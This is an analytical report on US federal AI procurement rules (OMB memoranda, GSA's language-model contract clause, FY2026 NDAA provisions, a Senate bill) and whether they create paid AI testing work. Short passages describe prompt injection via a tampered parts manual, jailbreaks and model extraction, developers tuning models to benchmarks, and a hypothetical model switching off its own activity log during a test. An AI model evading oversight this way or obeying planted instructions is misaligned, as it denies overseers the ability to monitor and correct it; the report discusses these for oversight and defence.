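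The memorandum exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them where they can. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB decides otherwise. A company considering in December 2026 whether to build a testing product around it could therefore count on about one more year of demand.

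### Existing papers or new work?

Agencies must request four items from every vendor of a language model. They may request more if needed to judge whether the model follows the principles. OMB does not say which items require new work, so the last column of the table is an inference from OMB's descriptions.

| Item | Required or optional | Would an existing document or feature do? |
|---|---|---|
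| Acceptable use policy | Required | Yes, the developer has typically written one |
| Model, system or data card | Required | Yes, if the developer has published a card; vendors seldom have all three types |
| Resources for users | Required | Yes, tutorials or developer guides count |
| A way for users to send feedback | Required | Yes, a general email inbox is enough |
| Training actions that affect factual accuracy | Optional | Partly; staff may have to write up what they did |
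| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) and content filters | Optional | Yes, but the developer may not have disclosed them before |
| Red-teaming for biased outputs | Optional | Only if the developer already does it |
| Training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators | Optional | Partly; staff may have to compile records |
| Results and methods of bias evaluations | Optional | Only if the vendor has run them |
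| Benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | Optional | Often, but an agency may want new runs, for example in several languages |
| Customer controls, such as custom instructions, tools for comparing outputs, and source citations | Optional | Yes, if the product has them; otherwise engineers must build them |
| Changes that a reseller or integrator made to the model | Optional | Perhaps not; that company may have to write its own account |

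A leading developer can meet the required part of the list almost entirely with documents from its website. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) reports that many AI developers already publish at least some of the information. OpenAI, for instance, published its GPT-5 system card before OMB wrote the memorandum. For such a company, the share of assurance spending that is new (n in the earlier formula) would be close to zero.

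The requirement might have more effect on developers that publish less. According to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and published a model card later. Making a card a condition of sale could prompt a developer to produce one sooner. But OMB sets no minimum level of detail, so the developer could write a short card without running any new tests.

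The optional list could create more demand for assurance work. OMB suggests that agencies may want extra documents for public-facing models, which would include the benefits chatbot. If the agency asked for a bias evaluation and the vendor had never done one, the vendor would have to pay staff to write pairs of politically opposed prompts, run them and compare the answers. The agency could consider the results when choosing the winner if the solicitation listed them as a selection criterion.

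This agency needs other work more, though. OMB tells agencies to limit extra requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles. Tests of factual accuracy qualify, but it is unclear whether an attempt to extract another claimant's records would. The agency would have to base that request on M-25-22 or on its own security rules. M-24-18, by contrast, had listed privacy and security alongside bias.

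Even the optional items are harder to get when an agency buys through a reseller. OMB acknowledges that the information a reseller can provide depends on the developer's cooperation, and asks agencies to allow for this. It also advises agencies, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

### What a vendor stands to lose

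OMB advises agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which would help an agency end the contract for default if a vendor refused to correct a breach. Under the executive order, a vendor that still fails to comply after a reasonable period to fix the problem must also pay to have its model removed from the agency's systems.

Labeling a requirement material also has consequences outside the contract. Crowell & Moring warns that failing to meet a material requirement could expose a vendor to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. The firm also warns that vendors could face challenges from rival bidders and exclusion from future contracts. These risks give vendors a strong reason not to submit false documents but a weaker reason to test more, since a vendor can reduce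 its legal risk by promising less and describing only what it has already done.

Withholding payment is also a weak threat when the price is close to zero. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok to the government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. For that contract, the cost of removing Grok and the damage to later sales would matter far more than losing the fee.

### Vendors that evaluate themselves

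Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that has pressed OMB for years to adopt rules on buying AI. In a March 2026 Lawfare article, Hickok welcomed the aims of M-26-04 but objected that it lets vendors evaluate their own products. The AI industry writes many of the standard benchmarks, and a developer can tune a model to score well on them even if it still fails in ordinary use. Hickok has interviewed more than 20 public purchasing officials, who all wanted meaningful transparency and thought that AI evaluations should be independent.

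Hickok also contrasts M-26-04 with M-25-22, which does provide for independent evaluation. This slightly overstates the difference, because OMB wrote M-26-04 to complement M-25-22, so an agency that buys a language model must still secure the right to test it on its own data. But M-25-22 lets the vendor run those tests, and M-26-04 does not require anyone to check the vendor's evidence on truthfulness or neutrality. None of M-25-21, M-25-22 or M-26-04 requires an outside assessor.

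Critics also raise concerns about existing contracts. Most large developers had federal agreements before December 2025, and agencies need to change those only "to the extent practicable" until a contract option comes up. Hickok's group and others had complained to OMB about Grok, citing outputs that included Holocaust denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". According to Hickok, the administration had imposed none by March 2026 and was expanding its use of Grok.

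Hickok also doubts that anyone can enforce the truth-seeking principle, because a language model reproduces patterns in its training data and has no mechanism for determining what is true. But the benefits agency can count how many of the chatbot's answers are right without knowing how it arrives at them. Neutrality is much harder to measure, since people disagree about which answers are neutral. OMB doesn't set a passing score for either principle.

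The administration deliberately kept the rules light. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI* order directed OMB to "avoid over-prescription" and let vendors comply in different ways. One argument for light rules is that there is no agreed test of political neutrality, and a detailed one might impose its author's views. Light rules are also easier for small companies to meet.

### How far agencies had complied by late 2026

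The best evidence concerns high-impact AI. After the April 3, 2026 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported the most progress, filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses already in operation, including AI that helps review colonoscopies, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department, which reported one high-impact use, said it was fully compliant.

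The record was less complete at other agencies. NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security was using a facial recognition app in law enforcement operations at the time. Some of these agencies may have caught up since April.

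Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in the Energy Department's inventory, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Reclassifying a use was an easier way to avoid the requirements. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot products out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may have been right, since neither kind of product is obviously used to make decisions about people, but they also removed the duty to test.

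Less evidence is available for M-26-04. The deadline for updated procedures was March 11, but two of the largest buyers were months late in producing standard wording. GSA's contract language for AI took effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), and the Pentagon's templates for the two principles, which Harper describes, are dated October 20.

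The high-impact category may be shrinking. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring fall outside it, including tools that help evaluate applicants. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasoned that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting it. The office's chief information officer called some agencies "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology found the clear instructions useful, but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will plainly influence who gets the job.

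The benefits agency could apply the same reasoning to its chatbot, since a caseworker reviews every claim. M-25-21 would then not require an impact assessment or a test before launch, though M-25-22's monitoring terms would still apply. But the caseworker would never see the people the chatbot had wrongly told not to apply.

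## The General Services Administration's contract clause for language models

GSA has turned OMB's guidance on language models into contract terms in clause 552.239-7001 of the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Much of the clause protects government data, but its terms on testing and model changes could create paid safety work.

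GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, so it did not have to finish formal rulemaking first. *RGO-2026-01* (GSA, 2026), the memo that lists these deviations, lets purchasing staff use new language immediately. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (K. Sophie Will, 2026), GSA added the AI clause to the memo in late September, and contracting officers may also put it into existing contracts at their discretion. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into a formal rule, and GSA has given no dates for that.

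### When the clause applies

The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agentic system (software that carries out tasks by itself), a document tool with a language model in it, or a similar product. The language model must be a material feature of the product and must take in or produce government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from Wiley. The benefits chatbot meets both conditions, so the clause applies whether or not the agency has classed it as high-impact.

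The clause has no effect in two situations, even if it is printed in the contract. One is when the contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems, for instance to draft invoices. The other is when a product includes a language model that the agency neither requires nor uses and that handles no government data. An example is case-management software with an assistant that the agency never switches on.

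When the clause applies, the contractor must pass it down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data. Suppose the benefits agency buys its chatbot from an integrator, and the developer hosts the model on its own servers. The developer then handles claimants' questions, so the integrator must get it to accept the clause. If the integrator instead downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never handles the data and has no obligations under the clause.

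The integrator remains responsible in both cases. It must use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, and its evidence of compliance consists of the flowdowns, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service or click-through licence. For example, if a developer's standard terms forbade automated testing, the government would still have the right to test.

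The clause will have the most effect through the contracts that GSA runs for the whole government. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the Schedule among the contracts GSA intended the clause to cover. To change the Schedule, GSA issues a "refresh", sending every company on it a contract modification. Companies then have 60 days to accept or risk losing their place, according to BuildSmart (2026), a blog from the law firm Bradley.

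GSA has postponed adding the clause to Schedule contracts more than once. It first planned to include the clause in Refresh 31 in the spring of 2026, and BuildSmart then expected it in Refresh 32. GSA later scheduled it for Refresh 34, on November 6. If GSA kept to that date and again allowed 60 days, companies have until early January 2027 to accept. Few Schedule orders from 2026 will therefore include the clause, unless a contracting officer added it to an individual order.

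### How the text changed between March and September

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026, as part of the planned changes to the Schedule. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA did not use the normal rulemaking process and that companies had little time to respond. The draft clause would have gone into every GSA contract for any AI capabilities. It prohibited AI components made or controlled by non-US entities and gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

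GSA published a second draft on June 17, this time in a Federal Register notice asking for comments before it decided between a deviation and a formal rule. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The June text covered only language models, narrowed the licence and softened the ban on foreign AI, but was stricter about political neutrality. It also assigned duties by role. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that developers, operators, integrators and service providers would all have had to comply, even those with no part in the main contract.

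More than 75 comments arrived over the summer. The table shows the terms that most affect testing and who must comply. The March entry on government tests draws on Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The June entry on the same subject reflects a complaint from BSA, a software industry association.

| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final text |
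|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All GSA contracts for AI capabilities | GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Neutrality and accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | A stricter duty to follow the principles | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers |
| Government tests | At any time, by undisclosed methods | Against standards that vendors could not see | Automated assessments on factors the government chooses |
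| Suspension | Allowed | Until the vendor fixes the performance problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Vendor pays, up to a cap | Vendor pays, up to 25% of the order |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Preference for US models, with checks on foreign control | Checks on foreign control, with exceptions for some open models |
| Flowdown | Subcontractors and "service providers" | The whole supply chain, by role | Subcontractors that handle government data |

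The vendors gained most on scope, cost and flowdown. The government kept its right to test and gained broader power to suspend a model, because the final text no longer ties suspension to a performance problem.

### Political neutrality gives way to factual answers

M-26-04 requires agencies to put the two Unbiased AI Principles into their contracts, so GSA's clause had to address them. Companies objected that they could not promise neutrality. Such a promise would have been especially awkward for integrators, who would have had to vouch for models that other companies had trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, raised this complaint among others in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). BSA asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and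 to judge models by widely available evaluation methods.

GSA largely accepted the request about effort. The final text drops the list of principles and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. The remaining requirement resembles the truth-seeking principle, but a contractor only has to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model follow it when users ask for facts.

This change probably reduces demand for testing. A vendor that promised a neutral model would have needed evidence of neutrality in case the government challenged it, and might have paid an outside laboratory to produce that evidence. If it promises only reasonable efforts, it needs a record of what its staff did. Some demand remains because contractors must still supply documentation and testing methods related to the principles if an agency asks.

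BSA's request for widely available test methods was less successful. The government may still assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Vendors can fairly complain that they can't prepare for a test whose criteria they don't know. A testing company could also sell a published benchmark more easily, since every vendor would want to run it before bidding, but developers could then tune their models to it.

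Jessica Tillipman, who runs the government procurement law programme at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause significantly better than the drafts, but worries that an official could still use the duty of objectivity to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test models for bias, but objects that neither contractors nor the public can easily interpret the words "unsolicited ideological content".

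That objection also matters for testing companies, which would struggle to build a test for unsolicited ideological content until GSA explains what the phrase covers.

### Open models

The drafts were hard to apply to models that anyone can download. A developer that posts a model online usually has no contract with its users and may not know who they are, so an integrator has nobody to pass the clause to. PSC (2026), an association of companies that sell services to the government, called it unworkable to extend the clause to these developers. ACT, which represents app developers, asked GSA in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) to exclude developers of open models who do not host them. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews said, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*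 (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir and Microsoft also objected.

GSA adopted Nvidia's principle for flowdown in general. For the terms on foreign ownership and control, it went further and distinguished three kinds of open AI. Contractors need not pass these terms down for fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data, or for open-LLM components, which are open-source software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data private.

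The distinction has a safety rationale, because an outsider who can see the training data has a better chance of detecting tampering. Its practical effect may be small, since few developers of leading models publish their training data, and so most of the downloadable models that an integrator would want to use are open-weight.

### The terms on testing and model changes

The right to run automated assessments is the most direct testing term. The contractor must use its best efforts to supply tools and interfaces for these assessments. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), an article that recommends parts of the clause to private companies, the right covers the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for the government's users. This matters for the benefits chatbot because its answers depend on the model, the integrator's instructions, the copy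 of the benefit rules that it searches and the filters that block some replies. A test of the model alone would miss faults in the other parts.

The clause allows the government to test but does not require it to. Many agencies lack technical staff and could leave the right unused for the whole contract. M-25-22 adds some pressure because it requires contracts to provide for regular monitoring, but neither document sets aside money for this work.

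The contractor must also tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change to the model that degrades its performance or truthfulness, weakens its guardrails or materially increases bias. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects the contractor found. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model is still running, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. The June draft had the same periods, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

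The seven-day deadline starts when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that rarely tests will have little to report. One that retests its chatbot every week will find more faults and send more notices, and may look less reliable than a competitor that never checks. An agency can correct for this only by running its own tests.

For agentic systems, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as which sources it retrieved, which model handled each request and when a human reviewer had access. Staff should be able to obtain this summary through a documented software interface. GSA notes that the record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an auditor can still use it to find out which rule a chatbot retrieved before it gave a claimant the wrong answer. If the product can't produce such records when the agency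 awards the contract, the contractor may offer an interim method and make its best efforts to build the feature.

The remaining terms require a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, and allow the agency to suspend use of the model at any time. If the agency does so, a vendor that charges per question loses income immediately, but one that has already collected an annual fee may lose nothing until the renewal.

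If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the vendor must help pay for decommissioning (removing the model from the agency's systems), up to 25% of the value of the affected order. That cap would be $500,000 on a $2 million order, which is enough to matter to most integrators, but about ten cents on an order at the $0.42 per agency that xAI agreed for Grok.

### One model update, step by step

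Suppose the benefits agency has ordered its chatbot from an integrator for $2 million a year, and the developer hosts the underlying model. The agency has 1,000 secret test questions based on past claims. Its order requires the model to answer at least 950 correctly, and the current model answers 960. The agency set that minimum itself, and neither Wiley nor FedScoop mentions a passing score in GSA's clause. All figures in this example are illustrative except the deadlines.

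On day 0, the developer announces that it will retire the model in 61 days and recommends a newer one. Anthropic gave this much notice in September 2026 for one of its Claude Sonnet models.

**Day 7.** The integrator has five business days to notify the agency. Because the developer controls the retirement date, the integrator does not have to give the agency a 30-day trial. It must only make its best efforts to provide access to the new model as soon as it can. If the agency had bought directly from the developer, the developer would have to make reasonable efforts to provide the 30-day trial.

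On day 14, the integrator connects a trial version of the chatbot to the new model. The agency has 47 days left to test it.

Between days 14 and 28, the agency's staff or a testing firm it hires puts the 1,000 questions to both versions and marks the 2,000 answers. At three minutes an answer, this takes 100 hours and costs the agency $15,000 at $150 an hour. The integrator pays for the trial version and the interface, and has probably included both in its price. Neither company has to run the agency's questions itself.

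On day 28, the new model answers 930 questions correctly. Most of the new errors concern survivors' benefits. The integrator now knows of a change that degrades performance, so it has seven days to send a formal notice. If it ran no tests of its own, it could presumably use the agency's results and the developer's published ones for the part of the notice about evaluation.

The 72-hour term does not apply here, because the contractor promised reasonable efforts at factual answers and a lower score does not prove that it broke this promise. The contractor would have to give notice within 72 hours if it discovered, for example, that a subcontractor had materially breached the terms on protecting claimants' data.

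**Days 35 to 61.** The integrator's engineers rewrite the chatbot's instructions and improve its search of the survivors' rules. The integrator pays for this work because of the 950 minimum in the order. Without that minimum, it could argue that it had met its obligations and ask for more money. The agency then spends another $7,500 to mark a second set of 1,000 answers.

If the score is still below 950 on day 61, the agency has no good option. It can suspend the chatbot and send claimants back to the telephone lines, or accept the weaker model for a while. It can't keep the old model, because neither it nor the integrator controls the developer's servers. It may also be able to terminate the order for cause, since the chatbot misses a standard in the contract. If removing the chatbot costs $700,000, the integrator owes at most $500,000 and the agency pays the rest.

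If another agency did nothing after day 7, the new model would go live on day 61 without any government test. If claimants asked 10,000 questions a month, of the same kinds as in the test, the chatbot would give about 300 more wrong answers a month than before. The integrator would have to give notice only once it, too, had noticed the decline.

Developers also change models without retiring them, for instance by adjusting the filters while keeping the same model name. The agency would then get no trial period and would depend on the seven-day notice, or on routine tests that happened to detect the change.

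### Which terms create outside demand

The government's right to test and the trial period for new models are the terms most likely to lead agencies to hire outside firms. Together they give an agency a reason to test and a date by which it needs the results, and developers replace their models often enough that the testing would be repeat work. But the amounts are modest. If 20 agencies each paid an outside firm $15,000 per update to check four updates a year, the total would be $1.2 million a year. Writing the test questions would cost more, but agencies would do that only once. Agencies with capable staff could also do all of this work themselves.

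The same terms could help companies that sell testing software. An agency that wants to compare an old model with a new one, perhaps from a different developer, needs a tool that works with both and will still exist when the update arrives. Developers' own tools are risky for this. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and interface to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day Anthropic's model retired, as Zava points out. An agency that had built its question set around the dashboard would have had to rebuild the set while testing a replacement model.

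As under M-26-04, the documentation that vendors must provide on request may or may not create demand for outside testing. A vendor without suitable test results may hire a firm to produce them, or it may describe its existing methods and wait to see whether the agency objects.

Most of the other terms create work inside the vendor. Lawyers have to negotiate the flowdowns, collect signed statements from subcontractors and decide within 72 hours whether an event counts as a material violation. Security engineers have to keep government data separate and, when the contract ends, delete all of it, including copies in places such as "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". The vendor must document the deletion in writing. According to PilieroMazza, a company could meet the June draft's duty to separate data by complying with FedRAMP, the government's security programme for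 cloud services. A company that had already gone through FedRAMP would have had little new to buy.

The clause's definition of protected records, which Tillipman influenced, adds to this internal work. At a listening session in July, Tillipman proposed a test for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection, and the final text closely resembles it. The definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works, even if no single record does so alone. For example, a log showing that an agency's managers asked about the same regional office 400 times in a week might reveal a plan to close it. Vendors ordinarily study such logs to improve their products, so their engineers will have to identify and protect them.

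The engineering for agentic systems is the part of this internal work closest to AI safety. A vendor whose product doesn't record its steps must now make its best efforts to add that feature, and it may buy monitoring software from another company instead of writing its own. The vendor's commercial customers could use the feature too.

Some in the industry still expect the clause to keep companies out of the federal market. Ross Nodurft, who leads the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, acknowledged many improvements in the final text but said several areas could still make it harder for companies to participate. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, PSC had asked for a phased timetable, and ACT had warned about the burden on small businesses. The legal work is another fixed cost that weighs most on small companies, which have to pay for much of it before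 they know whether any agency will place an order.

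## Defense rules on AI security, model assessment and testing

The Defense Department has its own supplement to the federal purchasing rules, and Congress often tells the department what to put in it, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that sets military policy and authorizes spending. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in that law, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

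Three of the provisions could lead to paid assurance work. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the department's own AI, section 1513 requires security rules for its AI contractors, and section 1533 requires a common method of assessing models.

To see how these rules differ, suppose the Army buys an AI assistant that tells mechanics which part to order for a broken truck. An integrator builds it on a commercial language model, a cloud company hosts it, and 3,000 mechanics use it.

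### A security policy for the department's own AI

Congress gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a single cybersecurity policy for its AI. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), lists attacks that ordinary security rules may miss. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Someone who hid instructions in a parts manual could make the Army's assistant order the wrong brake for every truck. The list also includes jailbreaks, model tampering, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model's abilities by querying it many times.

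The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. These standards bind the department and its staff. A vendor has to act only if the Army turns them into contract terms or asks for help with a test.

Congress also asked for a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report to the two armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must cover AI software that staff use without permission, and models from companies in foreign countries of concern. It must also analyse whether commercial products for controlling access to AI and protecting it while it runs could help the department. This analysis helps companies that sell such products by making officials study the market, but it does not require anyone to buy them.

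It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. The law requires it to report to the committees and does not require it to publish anything.

### Security rules for AI contractors

Section 1513 is the provision most likely to make vendors spend money. Congress ordered the department to write a framework of security practices for the AI it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) or taking "other similar action".

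According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address model theft, poisoned training data, tampering and insider threats, and must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Security must be proportionate to the risk. The highest level of security is for the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to target, and it must be similar to the protection of national security systems (those used in intelligence and military command).

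The rules apply to any company that has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. They must also fit the task. In the Army example, the cloud company might have to prove that nobody can copy the model from its servers, and the integrator might have to prove that nobody can alter the manuals.

The definitions of who and what the rules cover have three consequences for the market:

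- They include any "other agreement" with the department, which would seem to bring in the other transactions that fall outside the FAR. For those, the department would have to use the "similar action" route or negotiate the terms.
- A developer that sells its model only through the integrator has no agreement with the department. It would apparently have duties only under a flowdown clause.
- The covered technology includes software used to evaluate whether an AI system is trustworthy. A firm that sells testing tools to the Army may therefore have to meet the security rules itself, which would raise its costs.

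Congress also told the department to build on existing frameworks, including its programme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) reads this as an instruction to put the AI framework into CMMC. Some contractors need an outside assessor to pass CMMC, so AI security checks could become paid work for independent firms. The AI framework must also include an evaluation of commercial platforms for monitoring and assessing AI, which gives officials another reason to look at commercial products.

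Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the contract rules. The only deadline was for a status update, which the department owed Congress by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with the NDAA for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would be final in about autumn 2031.

The department may also choose light rules. Congress told it to weigh the rules' security benefits against the harm from slowing down AI. In an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, three weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues read the memo as a sign of how the department will decide, and want Congress to check that the department's cost-benefit analysis is rigorous.

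Crowell & Moring expects the rules to influence security standards well beyond defense, because the department buys so much. This is more plausible for security than for some other safety work, because a developer that protects a model's weights for the Army is usually protecting the same file that its commercial customers use. The benefit would be smaller if the developer put a separate copy on a classified network and protected only that copy.

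### A common method of assessing models

In section 1533, Congress told the department to set up a team to decide how it should assess AI models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the department's central AI office, heads the team. It includes technology and purchasing officials from the armed services. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets out four dates:

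1. The team had to exist by June 1, 2026.
2. By January 1, 2027, the department must name organisations to lead on AI in particular fields.
3. By June 1, 2027, the team must finish a standard assessment framework, with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules on what developers must document.
4. By January 1, 2028, the department must have assessed all its major AI systems.

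The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department is considering buying, which could directly affect purchases. If the guidelines called for testing the assistant on 500 real repair records, the Army could put that test in its solicitation, and a vendor with a weak product would have a reason to improve it before bidding.

An AI system counts as "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it supports military operations or the department's business, and it is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose failure would do serious harm. The mechanics' assistant has enough users and would qualify if it were connected to the Army's ordering system. A tool that helps 60 analysts choose targets has too few users to qualify, even if its mistakes would be dangerous.

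Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, and that excluding systems still in research leaves out the department's own most advanced AI. They also note that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

The schedule is slow compared with AI development. A system the Army bought in January 2026 could wait two years for its assessment, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 120 days to revise its procurement processes so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. That period ended in early October, about eight months before the framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the two efforts will fit together.

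Section 1533 could create work for testing firms, but it does not require the department to hire any and sets aside no money. The department's own staff can do the assessments, and the framework must include procedures for accepting assessments by other agencies. Accepting them avoids repeating tests, which is good for taxpayers but leaves firms fewer tests to sell.

| Section | What it requires | Whom it binds | Deadlines | Were they met? |
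|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for AI, and a review | The department | June 16 and August 31, 2026 | Unclear |
| 1513 | Security framework, then contract rules | The department, then its AI contractors | Status update by June 16, 2026; none for the framework or rules | Unclear for the update |
| 1533 | Assessment team, framework and assessments | The department | June 1, 2026 for the team; others run from January 2027 to January 2028 | Unclear for the team; the others have not arrived |

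The same uncertainty affects section 1535, which requires senior officials to form a committee on advanced AI and write a policy for evaluating it. The committee was due by April 1, but as of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that it existed. They do not treat this as proof that the department missed the deadline, because it does not have to announce such steps. Still, companies cannot rely on the committee's plans when deciding whether to hire testers, because it may not have met.

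In section 6603, Congress called for the intelligence agencies to have policies on testing standards for common uses of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The standards must cover performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness, among other qualities.

### The October 2026 contract templates

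In its contract wording, the department moved further on political neutrality than on security. On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, sent purchasing officials a memo on the Unbiased AI Principles, the White House's requirements that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper reports that he told them compliance was mandatory and attached three templates.

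Each template fits a different stage of a purchase. The office that wants the AI uses the first to choose which information to demand from vendors. The second is wording for the solicitation that specifies which documents companies are to submit, and the third is wording for the contract. Defense offices may adapt all three to the risk of a particular purchase.

In the Army example, the maintenance office would fill in the first template and the contracting officer would copy the second and third. The integrator would then ask the developer for its model card and usage policy. An attachment to the memo acknowledges, as OMB does, that an integrator may have less information than the developer.

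The templates make it easier for officers to ask for evidence, but that evidence is largely the documentation OMB's guidance already calls for. An office could use the flexibility to ask for new test results on a risky system or ask only for the minimum. Because OMB's guidance exempts national security systems, the templates will probably matter most for office software and other routine purchases.

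### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

A Senate bill would go further, though only for the largest contractors. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the department 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

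These companies would have to tell the department about their security measures and who has access to their model weights and training. They would also have to describe past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

The bill would require a company to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. The company would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.

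Suppose a developer's engineers notice on March 1 that a model has switched off its own activity log during a test. They study the case and conclude on March 15 that it is material. The report is then due on March 22, three weeks after they first saw the behaviour. If someone had instead stolen the weights on March 1 and the company had noticed the same day, the report would have been due on March 4.

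In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. Whether the bill would cover them depends partly on whether the regulations counted each contract's ceiling or its actual orders, which could total less than $100 million.

The department signed further agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic because the two were in dispute over limits on military use. Even if the bill covered every company in these deals, it would bind perhaps a dozen firms. Most are large enough to have security teams already, so much of the spending might not be new.

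The 90-day certification could still create some demand. An executive who must certify a list of everyone with access to the weights will want software that tracks access, and perhaps an outside review before signing. The duty to report worrying behaviour is closer to AI safety but, like GSA's seven-day notice of model changes, it gives a developer little reason to look for problems. As Vincent describes it, the bill is about reporting, so a company could comply without commissioning any independent tests.

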